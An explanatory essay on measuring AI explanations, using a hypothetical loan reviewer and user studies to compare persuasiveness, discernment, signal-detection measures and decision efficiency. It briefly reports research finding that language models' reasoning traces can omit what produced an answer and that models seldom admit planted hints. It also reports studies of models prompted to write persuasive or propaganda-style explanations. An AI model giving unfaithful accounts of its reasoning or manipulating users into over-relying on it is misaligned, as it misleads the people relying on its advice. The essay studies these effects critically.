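# Measuring AI explanations by persuasiveness and decision efficiency, and whether trust follows their quality

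## AI explanations and the seven aims they can serve

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that give people reasons for an AI system's outputs, and to the field that studies those methods. A bank may want to show why a loan looks risky, a hospital why a scan looks suspicious, or a streaming service why a film might appeal. The need for explanations comes mostly from machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a program's rules to data instead of engineers writing them by hand.

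Anyone can follow how a linear regression reaches its result, because it just adds up inputs, each multiplied by a weight. In a deep neural network, which engineers call a black box, thousands or billions of fitted numbers interact in non-linear ways. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, points out that nobody can conclusively trace such a network's output back to particular combinations of inputs.

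In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) see no need to explain a system's decisions if its errors have no serious consequences, or if people already accept it after long testing in real use. Their examples include ad servers and aircraft collision avoidance. They argue that explanations are needed when the people who build a system cannot write down everything they want from it. For example, a lender may want a fair loan model but have no complete definition of fairness to build into it. Someone who sees the reasons for individual decisions may notice what the definition left out.

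Lenders in the EU also have a legal motive. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision. The EU's AI Act classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems of this kind apply from 2 December 2027, under amendments that the European Parliament (2026) adopted in June.

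### One loan application, explained four ways

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer at a bank makes the final decision on loan applications. An AI system estimates each applicant's risk of default and recommends refusal whenever the estimate exceeds 12%. The average applicant's estimated risk is 8%. Dana has large debts and several missed payments, and her estimated risk is 18%, so the system recommends refusal. If the reviewer sees only that recommendation, with no explanation, this is called AI-only support, and it is the baseline for measuring what an explanation adds.

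A feature attribution divides the 10-point gap between Dana's estimate and the average applicant's among the facts in her file. The best-known method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In outline, it starts from the average applicant, adds Dana's facts one at a time, and records how far the estimate moves at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each fact's contributions. Suppose her debts add 4 points when they go in first, and her missed payments then add 7. In the opposite order, the missed payments add 3 and the debts add 8, so the averages are 6 points for the debts and 5 for the missed payments. Her long employment takes off 1 point in any order, which brings the total to the 10-point gap (6 + 5 − 1).

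Even a correct attribution is easy to misread. The reviewer might conclude from "debts: +6" that Dana would stand at 12% if her debts were average. She would stand at 10%, because her debts add 8 points on top of her missed payments, while the 6 is an average over the different orders in which the inputs can be added. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how laypeople misread explanations, trained a small neural network on credit data and paired SHAP with two other forms of explanation. One was a curve showing how an applicant's score changes as a single input varies and the rest stay fixed. The reviewer could read the 10% directly from such a curve.

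The study's remaining form was the counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the inputs that would change the output. For Dana, it might be that the system would have recommended approval if she had owed £5,000 less. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this may suit ordinary customers better than technical detail, and it does look like something a person can act on, but that can mislead people. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who is two years older by the time she meets the stated condition. She assumes the old counterfactual still holds, but with a complex model it may not. Going further than the stated change may not secure approval either.

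Explanations by similar examples let a user compare a case with past ones. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a loan officer who checks a recommendation to approve an applicant, Alice, by looking at similar people whose loans were also approved. An algorithm picks a small, varied set of past cases and weights them by importance. In the online demonstration presented in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), the officer also sees whether the similar customers repaid. This matters because repayment records give some evidence of whether the system's advice is good, whereas an attribution or a counterfactual describes only the system. Still, a handful of selected cases is weak evidence.

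Last, a language model can write out its reasons in sentences. It can do this after answering, or it can first produce a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), which is a series of intermediate steps leading up to the answer. Recent models separate the trace from the answer, and *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats them as two pieces of text. In a trace for Dana, the model might calculate the ratio of her debts to her income, review her missed payments and conclude that she should be refused.

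A reasoning trace is the easiest form of explanation to read, and perhaps the easiest to read too much into. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, accept that traces help experts check steps and engineers find bugs, but argue that a trace isn't a sufficient explanation without further checks, since it can omit what produced the answer. Traces can still affect answers. In the experiments of *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), hints that researchers planted in traces reliably changed the answers, though the models seldom acknowledged this afterwards. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and researchers need separate tests for it.

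### Explanations after the fact and models readable by design

Attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples are usually post hoc explanations, meaning that someone trains a model first and then applies a second method to explain what it does. The alternative is a model that people can read directly. A small decision tree, for example, might refuse a loan if the applicant's debts exceed half of their income and they have missed more than two payments. Another example is the generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input.

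A readable model is its own explanation, whereas a post hoc explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that designers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start, and that explaining black boxes instead will probably prolong bad practice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more open to complex models. They note that these can predict better and that regulators might accept some loss of explainability in return, given adequate safeguards. They also cite an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes at once. If that is roughly right, people cannot in practice read a decision tree with two hundred branches, even though decision trees are classed as readable models.

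A language model's reasons do not fit neatly on either side, because the model writes them itself in plain words but its computation remains as hard to read as before. Arya and colleagues have a category for this, the self-explaining model. One of their methods learns from reasons that past loan officers wrote, then gives both a recommendation and a reason in the officers' own language for each new applicant.

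All of these are local explanations when they concern one decision, such as Dana's. A global explanation covers the whole model's behaviour. A bank executive who wants to know whether the system generally relies on sensible factors needs a global explanation, perhaps a surrogate, which is a simple model that imitates the complex one closely enough to stand in for it.

### The seven aims

Which form is best depends on what the explanation is for. The standard list of purposes comes from research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, books or cameras. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, set out seven aims. Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, later turned each into a statement about an explanation, which users rate on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "a great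 deal". With a loan in place of a film, the tests look like this:

| Aim | Purpose | Test: "This explanation…" |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | helps me see what the recommendation rests on |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | lets me point out a mistake in its reasoning |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | helps me trust the recommendation |
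| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | helps me judge how this loan will turn out |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | makes me want to follow the recommendation |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | helps me decide sooner |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | makes the recommendations easier to work with |

The list separates qualities that people often lump together when they call an explanation good. Tintarev and Masthoff observe that "It is a funny comedy" may help a viewer choose well even if the system picked the film only because people with similar tastes liked it. In that case, the explanation is effective but not transparent. Balog and Radlinski call this kind of reason a justification, meaning a plausible case for the item, and reserve the word "explanation" for an honest account of how the system arrived at the suggestion.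 By that definition, much of what companies call explanation would be justification.

Ratings also don't distinguish the aims well. Balog and Radlinski found strong correlations among users' scores for the aims, with satisfaction related to many of the others and scrutability more distinct. Explanations that serve one aim may actually serve several, but it seems at least as likely that people who like an explanation rate it higher on every aim.

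Behaviour gives firmer measures for some aims. Persuasiveness is how much an explanation raises the rate at which the credit reviewer accepts the system's advice, right or wrong. Decision efficiency is the time and mental effort a decision takes. Effectiveness is how much the explanation improves decisions, judged against the right answer or the later outcome, and it is by far the slowest to measure. A loan may take years to go bad, and if the bank refuses Dana, it never learns whether she would have repaid. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will do well at something that matters to the user, so researchers mostly measure it by asking users. Acting on the advice is reliance, which is different from trust.

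Tintarev and Masthoff warn that the aims can conflict, so anyone who evaluates an explanation must first state which aim they are testing. An explanation that persuades people to accept poor suggestions, for example, lowers effectiveness. Transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on what users think of the system's workings once they see them. The two researchers found another conflict when they tested descriptions tailored to each user's tastes, which they expected to help people choose films and cameras. People liked the tailored descriptions better than plain ones but made worse decisions with them. One of these descriptions, which Tintarev showed in a later lecture, *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?* (2023), said that a film unfortunately belonged to a genre the user did not want to see, and then listed its stars.

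Researchers have proposed many more criteria than these seven. *Explainability in Focus* (2025), Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report of a research seminar, includes a talk in which Timo Speith counted nearly 250 properties that 160 publications had proposed for evaluating explanations. Many of these properties overlap or appear under different names. The seminar's participants concluded, much as Tintarev and Masthoff had, that designers can rarely optimise every criterion at once and have to choose by context.

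### Three levels of evaluation

After choosing an aim, a researcher must also decide how closely the test should resemble real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels.

The most realistic studies, which are also slow and expensive, have people do their usual job with the explanation in front of them. For example, credit reviewers would decide applications, and researchers would see whether they caught more errors or discriminated less. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the explanations held to a demanding standard, the explanations that human experts write for the same task.

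The middle level keeps real people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what would have to change for the output to change. Choosing between explanations mostly measures convincingness, or how correct an explanation seems to its reader. Predicting the output tests only whether the reader understands the system. A reviewer could predict every recommendation correctly even if some of them were mistaken.

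At the third level, researchers evaluate explanations without involving people. They score them by a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains. This costs little, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy corresponds to something useful.

Published work is mostly at that last level. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested tests with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run such tests. The true share is probably higher, since a paper can report a user study without using the search terms, and an earlier survey they cite found tests with users in about one in five of 300 papers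 from leading conferences. But some of the 128 did little more than ask participants to answer yes or no to whether they thought a method was explainable.

A realistic study can still test the wrong aim. Suppose the bank adds explanations to its system and follows its own reviewers on live applications. They now accept 85% of the recommendations, up from 70%, spend nine minutes on a file instead of twelve, and report more trust in the system. All of this could happen even if most of the newly accepted recommendations were wrong and the explanations described nothing that the system did. The bank therefore needs to know what it can learn about an explanation from acceptance and speed, and whether trust rises with the quality of explanations or only with how good they sound.

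## Persuasiveness: how often users accept the advice

If acceptance at the bank rises from 70% to 85% after the system adds explanations, and nothing else has changed, the persuasiveness of the explanations is 15 percentage points. To rule out other causes, the bank should randomly choose which reviewers see explanations and which get AI-only support. If it compares this year with last year instead, some of the 15 points may come from better recommendations or from reviewers growing used to the system.

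### Acceptance, weight of advice and ratings

Reviewers can agree with a system without relying on it. A reviewer who would have refused Dana anyway adds to the acceptance rate, though the advice changed nothing. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore uses two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Suppose a reviewer decides 100 applications before seeing the advice and disagrees with the system on 40 of them. If she switches on 10 of the 40, her agreement fraction is 70% and her switch fraction is 25%. If an explanation gets her to switch on 25, the fractions are 85% and 62.5%. The switch fraction shows much better how much the explanation influenced her, but it requires her to decide before seeing any advice. Few people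 do that in ordinary work, and it may make her more attached to her own answer.

When the advice is a number, people can also follow it part of the way. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the reviewer first puts Dana's risk of default at 10%. The system estimates 18%, and the reviewer settles on 14%. Her weight of advice is (14 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 0.5, so she moved halfway. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. It is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. The measure is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, and erratic if the two are close. A reviewer who goes from 17% to 19% on advice of 18% has a weight of 2, although she moved only two points.

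*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that people in a forecasting experiment gave advice from a company's AI system an average weight of 0.38, meaning they moved a little over a third of the way toward the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses a cruder measure that counts any positive weight as reliance, so a change from 10% to 10.5% counts the same as full adoption.

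On this scale, an explanation's persuasiveness is how much it raises the average weight compared with the same advice alone. The comparison is fair only if everything else about the advice stays the same, including its stated source. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), people responded more strongly to AI advice than to human advice on three tasks, but less strongly on a fourth, spotting sarcasm.

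The formula doesn't include the true answer. If 18% of applicants like Dana default, the reviewer halved her error by moving from 10% to 14%. If 10% of them default, she was already right and the advice moved her four points too high. Her weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that acceptance, switching and weight of advice all describe how much people rely on a system. Researchers have to look at good and bad advice separately to find out whether people rely on it appropriately.

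Researchers can also measure persuasiveness by how much an explanation changes users' ratings. If people who see only a recommended film's title rate their interest at 3 out of 5, and people who also see an explanation rate it at 4, the explanation's measured effect is one point. Researchers studying recommender systems first measured explanations this way.

### From film recommendations to book recommendations

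Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, showed users of a film website 21 versions of an explanation for a film recommendation and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to see the film. The highest-scoring version was a plain bar chart of ratings from people with similar tastes, with the good ratings grouped together and the bad ratings grouped together. The scale measures intention, so an explanation could have scored highest even if it led people to films they hated.

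Bilgic and Mooney (2005) addressed this problem in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion*. Their participants rated a book from the explanation alone, without seeing its title or author, and then rated it again after learning about the book itself. If someone gives a book 4.5 at first and 3.5 afterwards, the explanation led them to overrate it by one point. The bar chart of similar people's ratings, modelled on the winner of the earlier film study, led people to overrate the books. A list of keywords that matched the reader's tastes produced first ratings closer to the second ones.

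An explanation that makes people overrate half the books by two points and underrate the other half by two points produces an average difference of zero, even though it misleads them about every book. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also checked whether the two ratings rose and fell together. Their second rating only approximated what participants would have thought of each book after reading it, since they read an online shop's pages about the book instead.

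A user's rating of an item with an explanation minus the rating without one measures persuasiveness. Subtracting the rating given after trying the item instead shows how far the explanation misled the user, which bears on effectiveness. A streaming service can quickly collect data on persuasiveness by counting clicks, but Son and Bolton (2025) point out in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* that a click does not necessarily mean the user is satisfied.

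Asking users directly does not solve the problem. For the ratings described earlier, Balog and Radlinski had people recommend films to an imaginary friend about to take a flight, and write each explanation with one of the seven aims in mind. When recipients rated the explanations, persuasiveness and effectiveness were among the aims whose scores rose and fell together. A high effectiveness score therefore adds little information to a high persuasiveness score. It also reflects only the user's prediction that the explanation will help, since nobody compared the scores with the quality of anyone's choices.

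Recipients rated explanations much higher when they liked the recommended film, so the scores did not reflect the explanations alone. Trying to persuade did not seem to help. When recipients judged one film at a time, explanations written to persuade averaged 2.86 out of 4 for persuasiveness, against 3.27 for explanations written to help the friend decide well and 3.12 for a neutral description taken from a search engine. Each average comes from only around 30 ratings, so these gaps could be due to chance.

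Users' opinions of explanations can also differ from their behaviour. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a system that advises on hospital rotas. Participants welcomed its explanations and spent time looking at them, and four said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. However, the explanations had no significant effect on how much advice participants accepted.

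### Two explanations with the same acceptance rate

Acceptance rates at least record behaviour, but they combine acceptance of right advice with acceptance of wrong advice, which a bank would want to measure separately. Suppose the bank's system is right in 80 of 100 cases and wrong in 20, and the bank tries two explanations, A and B.

| | AI-only support | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
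| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 60 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 10 | 17 | 9 |
| Acceptance rate | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Discernment | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 70 | 71 | 87 |

Both explanations raise acceptance from 70% to 85%, so they are equally persuasive, but they differ in discernment, which is the rate at which users accept right advice minus the rate at which they accept wrong advice. Statisticians who assess medical tests call this quantity Youden's J. With AI-only support, the reviewer accepts 60 of 80 right recommendations (75%) and 10 of 20 wrong ones (50%), so her discernment is 0.25. With explanation A, she accepts 85% of each, so it falls to 0. With explanation B, she accepts 95% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones, so it rises to 0.50.

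A decision is correct if she accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. With explanation A, she makes 68 + 3 = 71 correct decisions, one more than before, even though she no longer distinguishes right recommendations from wrong ones. She gains eight by accepting more right advice and loses seven by accepting more wrong advice. The gain is larger because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones four to one. A bank that tracked only correct decisions would record a small improvement.

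That improvement becomes a loss if accepting a wrong recommendation costs the bank more than about 1.14 times as much as rejecting a right one (8 divided by 7). If the bank accepted every recommendation without a reviewer, it would get 80 decisions right, so having a reviewer is worthwhile only with explanation B.

Explanations of both kinds may exist. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was right on six questions in ten. People who saw only the system's answer agreed with 62.5% of its right answers. For 27.5% of its wrong answers, they rejected the advice and found the correct answer themselves. When the system also wrote out its reasoning, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. This resembles explanation B, and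 the gain in accuracy was well beyond chance, even with only 20 people in each group. Participants still left more than half of the system's errors uncorrected.

On visual puzzles, the same researchers got a result that looks more like explanation A. People who read a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Another group, who saw the probability the system assigned to each possible answer, agreed with 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. These differences were not statistically significant. If they are real, a likely reason is that readers can check a written argument about a logic question line by line, but a description of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture.

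Cohen and colleagues also ran a smaller study of the puzzles, in which 27 people answered unaided, then after seeing the system's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the system's answer and was 48.8% with the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation. If the study had introduced the answer and explanation together, a before-and-after comparison would have made the accuracy gain from the answer look like an effect of the explanation.

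### Sensitivity and the readiness to accept

Explanations A and B both changed how readily the reviewer accepted advice, but only B made her better at telling right advice from wrong. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately.

The theory assumes that every recommendation gives the reviewer some impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but the impressions vary, so some wrong recommendations look sounder than some right ones. She accepts whenever the impression is above a threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from right advice and the average from wrong advice, in standard deviations:

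d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of right recommendations that the user accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones that she accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means she cannot tell right advice from wrong.

The position of her threshold is the response bias, c:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

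A negative c means that the reviewer leans towards accepting the advice, and a positive c means that she leans towards rejecting it. With AI-only support, her d′ is 0.67 and her c is −0.34. Explanation A lowers d′ to 0 and c to −1.04. Explanation B raises d′ to 1.77 and lowers c to −0.76. Both explanations make her more inclined to accept the advice, but only B makes her better at judging it.

Sensitivity and discernment usually agree in direction but can differ in size. Suppose one reviewer accepts 55% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice, and another accepts 95% and 85%. Both have a discernment of 0.10, but their d′ values are 0.25 and 0.61, because a ten-point gap near the top of the scale requires a larger difference between impressions of right and wrong advice. Discernment is easier to explain to a manager and needs no assumptions. d′ depends on the bell curves being roughly the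 right shape and equally wide, but if they are, it does not change just because people become more willing to accept advice.

Having few cases per person also causes an arithmetical problem. If a reviewer accepts all four of the right recommendations she sees, her H is 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses a standard correction that adds one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of cases, so 4 out of 4 becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. This makes the calculation possible, but four cases are still very little evidence about a reviewer.

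Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a mathematical model to show that a lean towards acceptance improves decisions when the system is more accurate than the person and can harm them when the person is more accurate. They then examined ten sets of experimental data with over 41,000 decisions, from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos. On the whole, people were too reluctant to take advice. When the system disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63.

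In such conditions, an explanation that only persuaded people could raise accuracy. The clearest case is a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. The system was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, so people would have done better by accepting more of its advice. This is the best argument for persuasiveness as a goal, but it applies only where the system is already known to be much better than its users. On such a task, the organisation should probably ask why it wants users to overrule the system at all. Explanations also do not reliably persuade people. Berger and colleagues had data on 16 versions of the tasks with explanations, and found no clear overall pattern in either sensitivity or bias.

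### Explanations written to persuade

Researchers can use language models to vary how persuasive an explanation is while keeping the advice the same. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) did this with 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether a person in US census data earned more than a certain amount, and the other half predicted whether a secondary school pupil had passed a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time.

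One group in each half saw only the prediction. The other three also read an explanation by the model, which had been told either to explain the prediction, to explain it in a persuasive style, or to explain it in a style of propaganda and logical fallacies. In one explanation of the last kind, a 28-year-old manager wields her degree "like a sword of triumph". Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

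Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive text would make people follow the system more and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). Reliance did, but not in the predicted order. People followed the prediction significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with no explanation. The moderately persuasive text had a similar effect that narrowly missed significance. The rate fell back with the propaganda, perhaps because participants found it ridiculous. By the behavioural definition, the neutral explanation was therefore the most persuasive.

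Relying more often on a system that was usually right should have made people more accurate, but it did not. To find out why, Marusich and colleagues analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some conditions more. These effects can cancel out. In a hypothetical system that is right in 70 cases of 100, an explanation might raise acceptance of right predictions by 3 percentage points and of wrong ones by 7. People would then gain 2.1 correct decisions per hundred and lose 2.1, so their accuracy would stay the same while their overall acceptance rose by 4.2 points.

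This looks like a milder version of explanation A, but the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had not planned it in advance. In another unplanned, exploratory comparison, about 30% of people were more accurate than the system with the prediction alone, 31% with the neutral explanation, and 23% and 24% with the two persuasive ones. This difference could be due to chance.

The propaganda also slowed people down, by an amount that varied widely from person to person. The recorded times probably understate this slowdown. The explanations appeared word by word, with an average delay of about a sixteenth of a second per word, and the timer started only after the last word. For an explanation of 160 words, the researchers would have missed about ten seconds. In the group without explanations, the timer started as soon as the prediction appeared.

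GPT-4o was already an old model when the study came out. Marusich and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found similar differences between the three styles of text, but they did not test the new texts on people. The propaganda instruction also filled the text with exaggeration, so it changed more than persuasiveness. A persuasive explanation without this exaggeration might do more to raise acceptance of wrong advice.

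### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

In most of these experiments, participants could form their own view of the case. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how explanations affect users who have almost nothing else to judge by. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually too little to solve the problem.

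Each person saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace instead. The fourth read an explanation of why the answer was right, which another model wrote afterwards. The fifth read a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

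Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their acceptance rates can be used to check this. The last three columns of the table can be calculated from the first two.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | d′ | c |
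|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 | 0.39 | −0.22 |

People who saw the reasoning trace told right answers from wrong ones just as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation. Traces made people more inclined to accept answers, while two-sided explanations did not change this inclination compared with showing only the answer. Even so, people who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points.

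Palod and colleagues also describe the two-sided explanation as the only one with which people both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the bare answer, but the summary of the trace also did both, by smaller margins. False trust, which they measure as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lower with every kind of explanation (40.9% to 43.9%) than with the bare answer (47.3%).

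Each condition had only 25 people judging eight answers each, which gives about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If every judgement is treated as independent, discernment is 0.15 higher with the trace than with the bare answer, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.34. The interval for the two-sided explanation is almost the same. Both include zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that either kind of explanation improved discernment, or that one is better than the other. The experiment would have needed roughly 85 people per condition to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 0.15. The rise in acceptance of right answers with a trace or a one-sided explanation is just statistically significant, but it might not be in an analysis that accounted for repeated judgements by the same people and of the same problems.

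If the rates are nevertheless accurate, whether the two-sided explanation or the trace is preferable depends on how often the system is right. When half of the answers are wrong, as here, both lead to about 60% correct judgements. Two-sided explanations would then be safer if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If the system were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, traces would lead to 72% correct judgements and two-sided explanations to 66%. But people would probably accept more of such a system's answers, and accepting all of them would lead to 90% correct judgements.

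Two-sided explanations may also suit some users better than others. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone and 64.0% with arguments on both sides. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80.0% with the answer alone and 61.5% with arguments on both sides. That last group is tiny, but reasons to doubt a correct answer could plausibly unsettle someone who had recognised it.

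After each problem, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the system reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of traces. A company that chose by this rating would pick one-sided explanations, and participants accepted wrong answers most often with that type. A different model wrote the one-sided explanations after seeing only the problem and the answer, so they could not describe how DeepSeek R1 reached that answer.

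The published percentages imply that participants who called a trace helpful accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, a discernment of about 0.04. Those who called it unhelpful accepted 53% and 22%, a discernment of about 0.30. Nearly all of the discernment in the trace condition therefore came from cases where participants called the trace unhelpful. A muddled trace may be a useful warning that the answer is wrong. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided not to believe the answer.

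## Decision efficiency: the time and effort a decision takes

In the hypothetical bank example, explanations A and B both raise acceptance to 85%. Suppose the reviewer takes 3 minutes per case with AI-only support, 1 minute with A and 4 minutes with B. A bank that judged explanations by acceptance and speed would choose A, even though the reviewer can no longer tell right advice from wrong when she uses A.

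### Measures of time and effort

The simplest measure is time per decision, but it depends on when timing starts and stops. Marusich and colleagues left out the time an explanation takes to appear, and an omission like this can reverse a result. Suppose someone deliberates for 60 seconds without an explanation. With one, they read for 40 seconds and then deliberate for 30. The explanation saves 30 seconds if researchers leave out the reading time, but adds 10 if they include it. Employers pay for the reading time too, so they should count it.

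Decision times can also mislead if timing stops too early. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could choose to do more research instead of giving a verdict. If the bank's reviewers had that option, a file they sent back after 30 seconds would look like a very fast decision, even though most of the work remained. Participants in the experiment also had at most five minutes per claim, after which the evidence and explanations disappeared and they had to decide. Average times under such a limit understate how long the hardest cases would take without it.

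Some people work more slowly than others, so *To Rely or Not to Rely?* divides the time a person spends on the advice by the time the same person took to answer unaided. A manager would more likely count cases per hour, which accounts for the pauses between cases but also rises if reviewers pick the easy ones.

Researchers mostly measure mental effort by asking people about it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants rated the statement "I found this task difficult" from 1 to 5. A decision can take a long time without much effort, for example when people have to wait for a slow system. Extra effort is also not always a fault in an explanation. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews about a system that helps determine how far a cancer has spread. The most detailed of its three types of explanation made the system more transparent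 but also increased users' cognitive load.

Other scores combine speed with accuracy. The inverse efficiency score, used in psychology, is the average time divided by the share of correct answers. By this measure, the reviewer takes 4.3 minutes per correct decision with AI-only support, 1.4 with explanation A and 4.6 with explanation B. Correct decisions per hour give the same ranking. On either score, A is about three times as efficient as B.

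### What a fast error costs

Both scores count an error as wasted time and nothing worse. The hourly figures for the bank show what this leaves out.

| | AI-only support | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Cases per hour | 20 | 60 | 15 |
| Correct decisions per hour | 14 | 42.6 | 13.05 |
| Errors per hour | 6 | 17.4 | 1.95 |

Let a correct decision gain the bank 1 unit and an error cost it k units. An hour of the reviewer's work is then worth:

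with A: 42.6 − 17.4k

with B: 13.05 − 1.95k

A and B are equal when 15.45k = 29.55, so B is better once k exceeds about 1.9. For a lender, k could easily be higher than that, at least for errors that lead to bad loans, because a default can cost far more than a repaid loan earns. If k is 3, the bank gains 7.2 units an hour with B, loses 4 with AI-only support and loses 9.6 with A. The reviewer's average decision loses money with both A and AI-only support, but the hourly loss is larger with A because she makes three times as many decisions.

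Accepting every recommendation unread already beat explanation A on correct decisions, and it does better whatever an error costs. Of the same 60 recommendations, 48 would be right and 12 wrong, for a value of 48 − 12k. That is 5.4 + 5.4k more than with A, and it takes almost no time. (If k is above 4, accepting everything loses money as well, and the bank should do neither.)

The break-even point of 1.9 assumes that another file is always waiting. If the bank receives only 100 applications a week, B takes five hours longer than A and produces 16 more correct decisions, which are worth 16 + 16k. Even if k is 1, that is 32 units, or 6.4 for each extra hour. B is then the better choice unless an hour of the reviewer's time costs more than 6.4 times what a correct decision earns.

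### Cheaper checking or no checking

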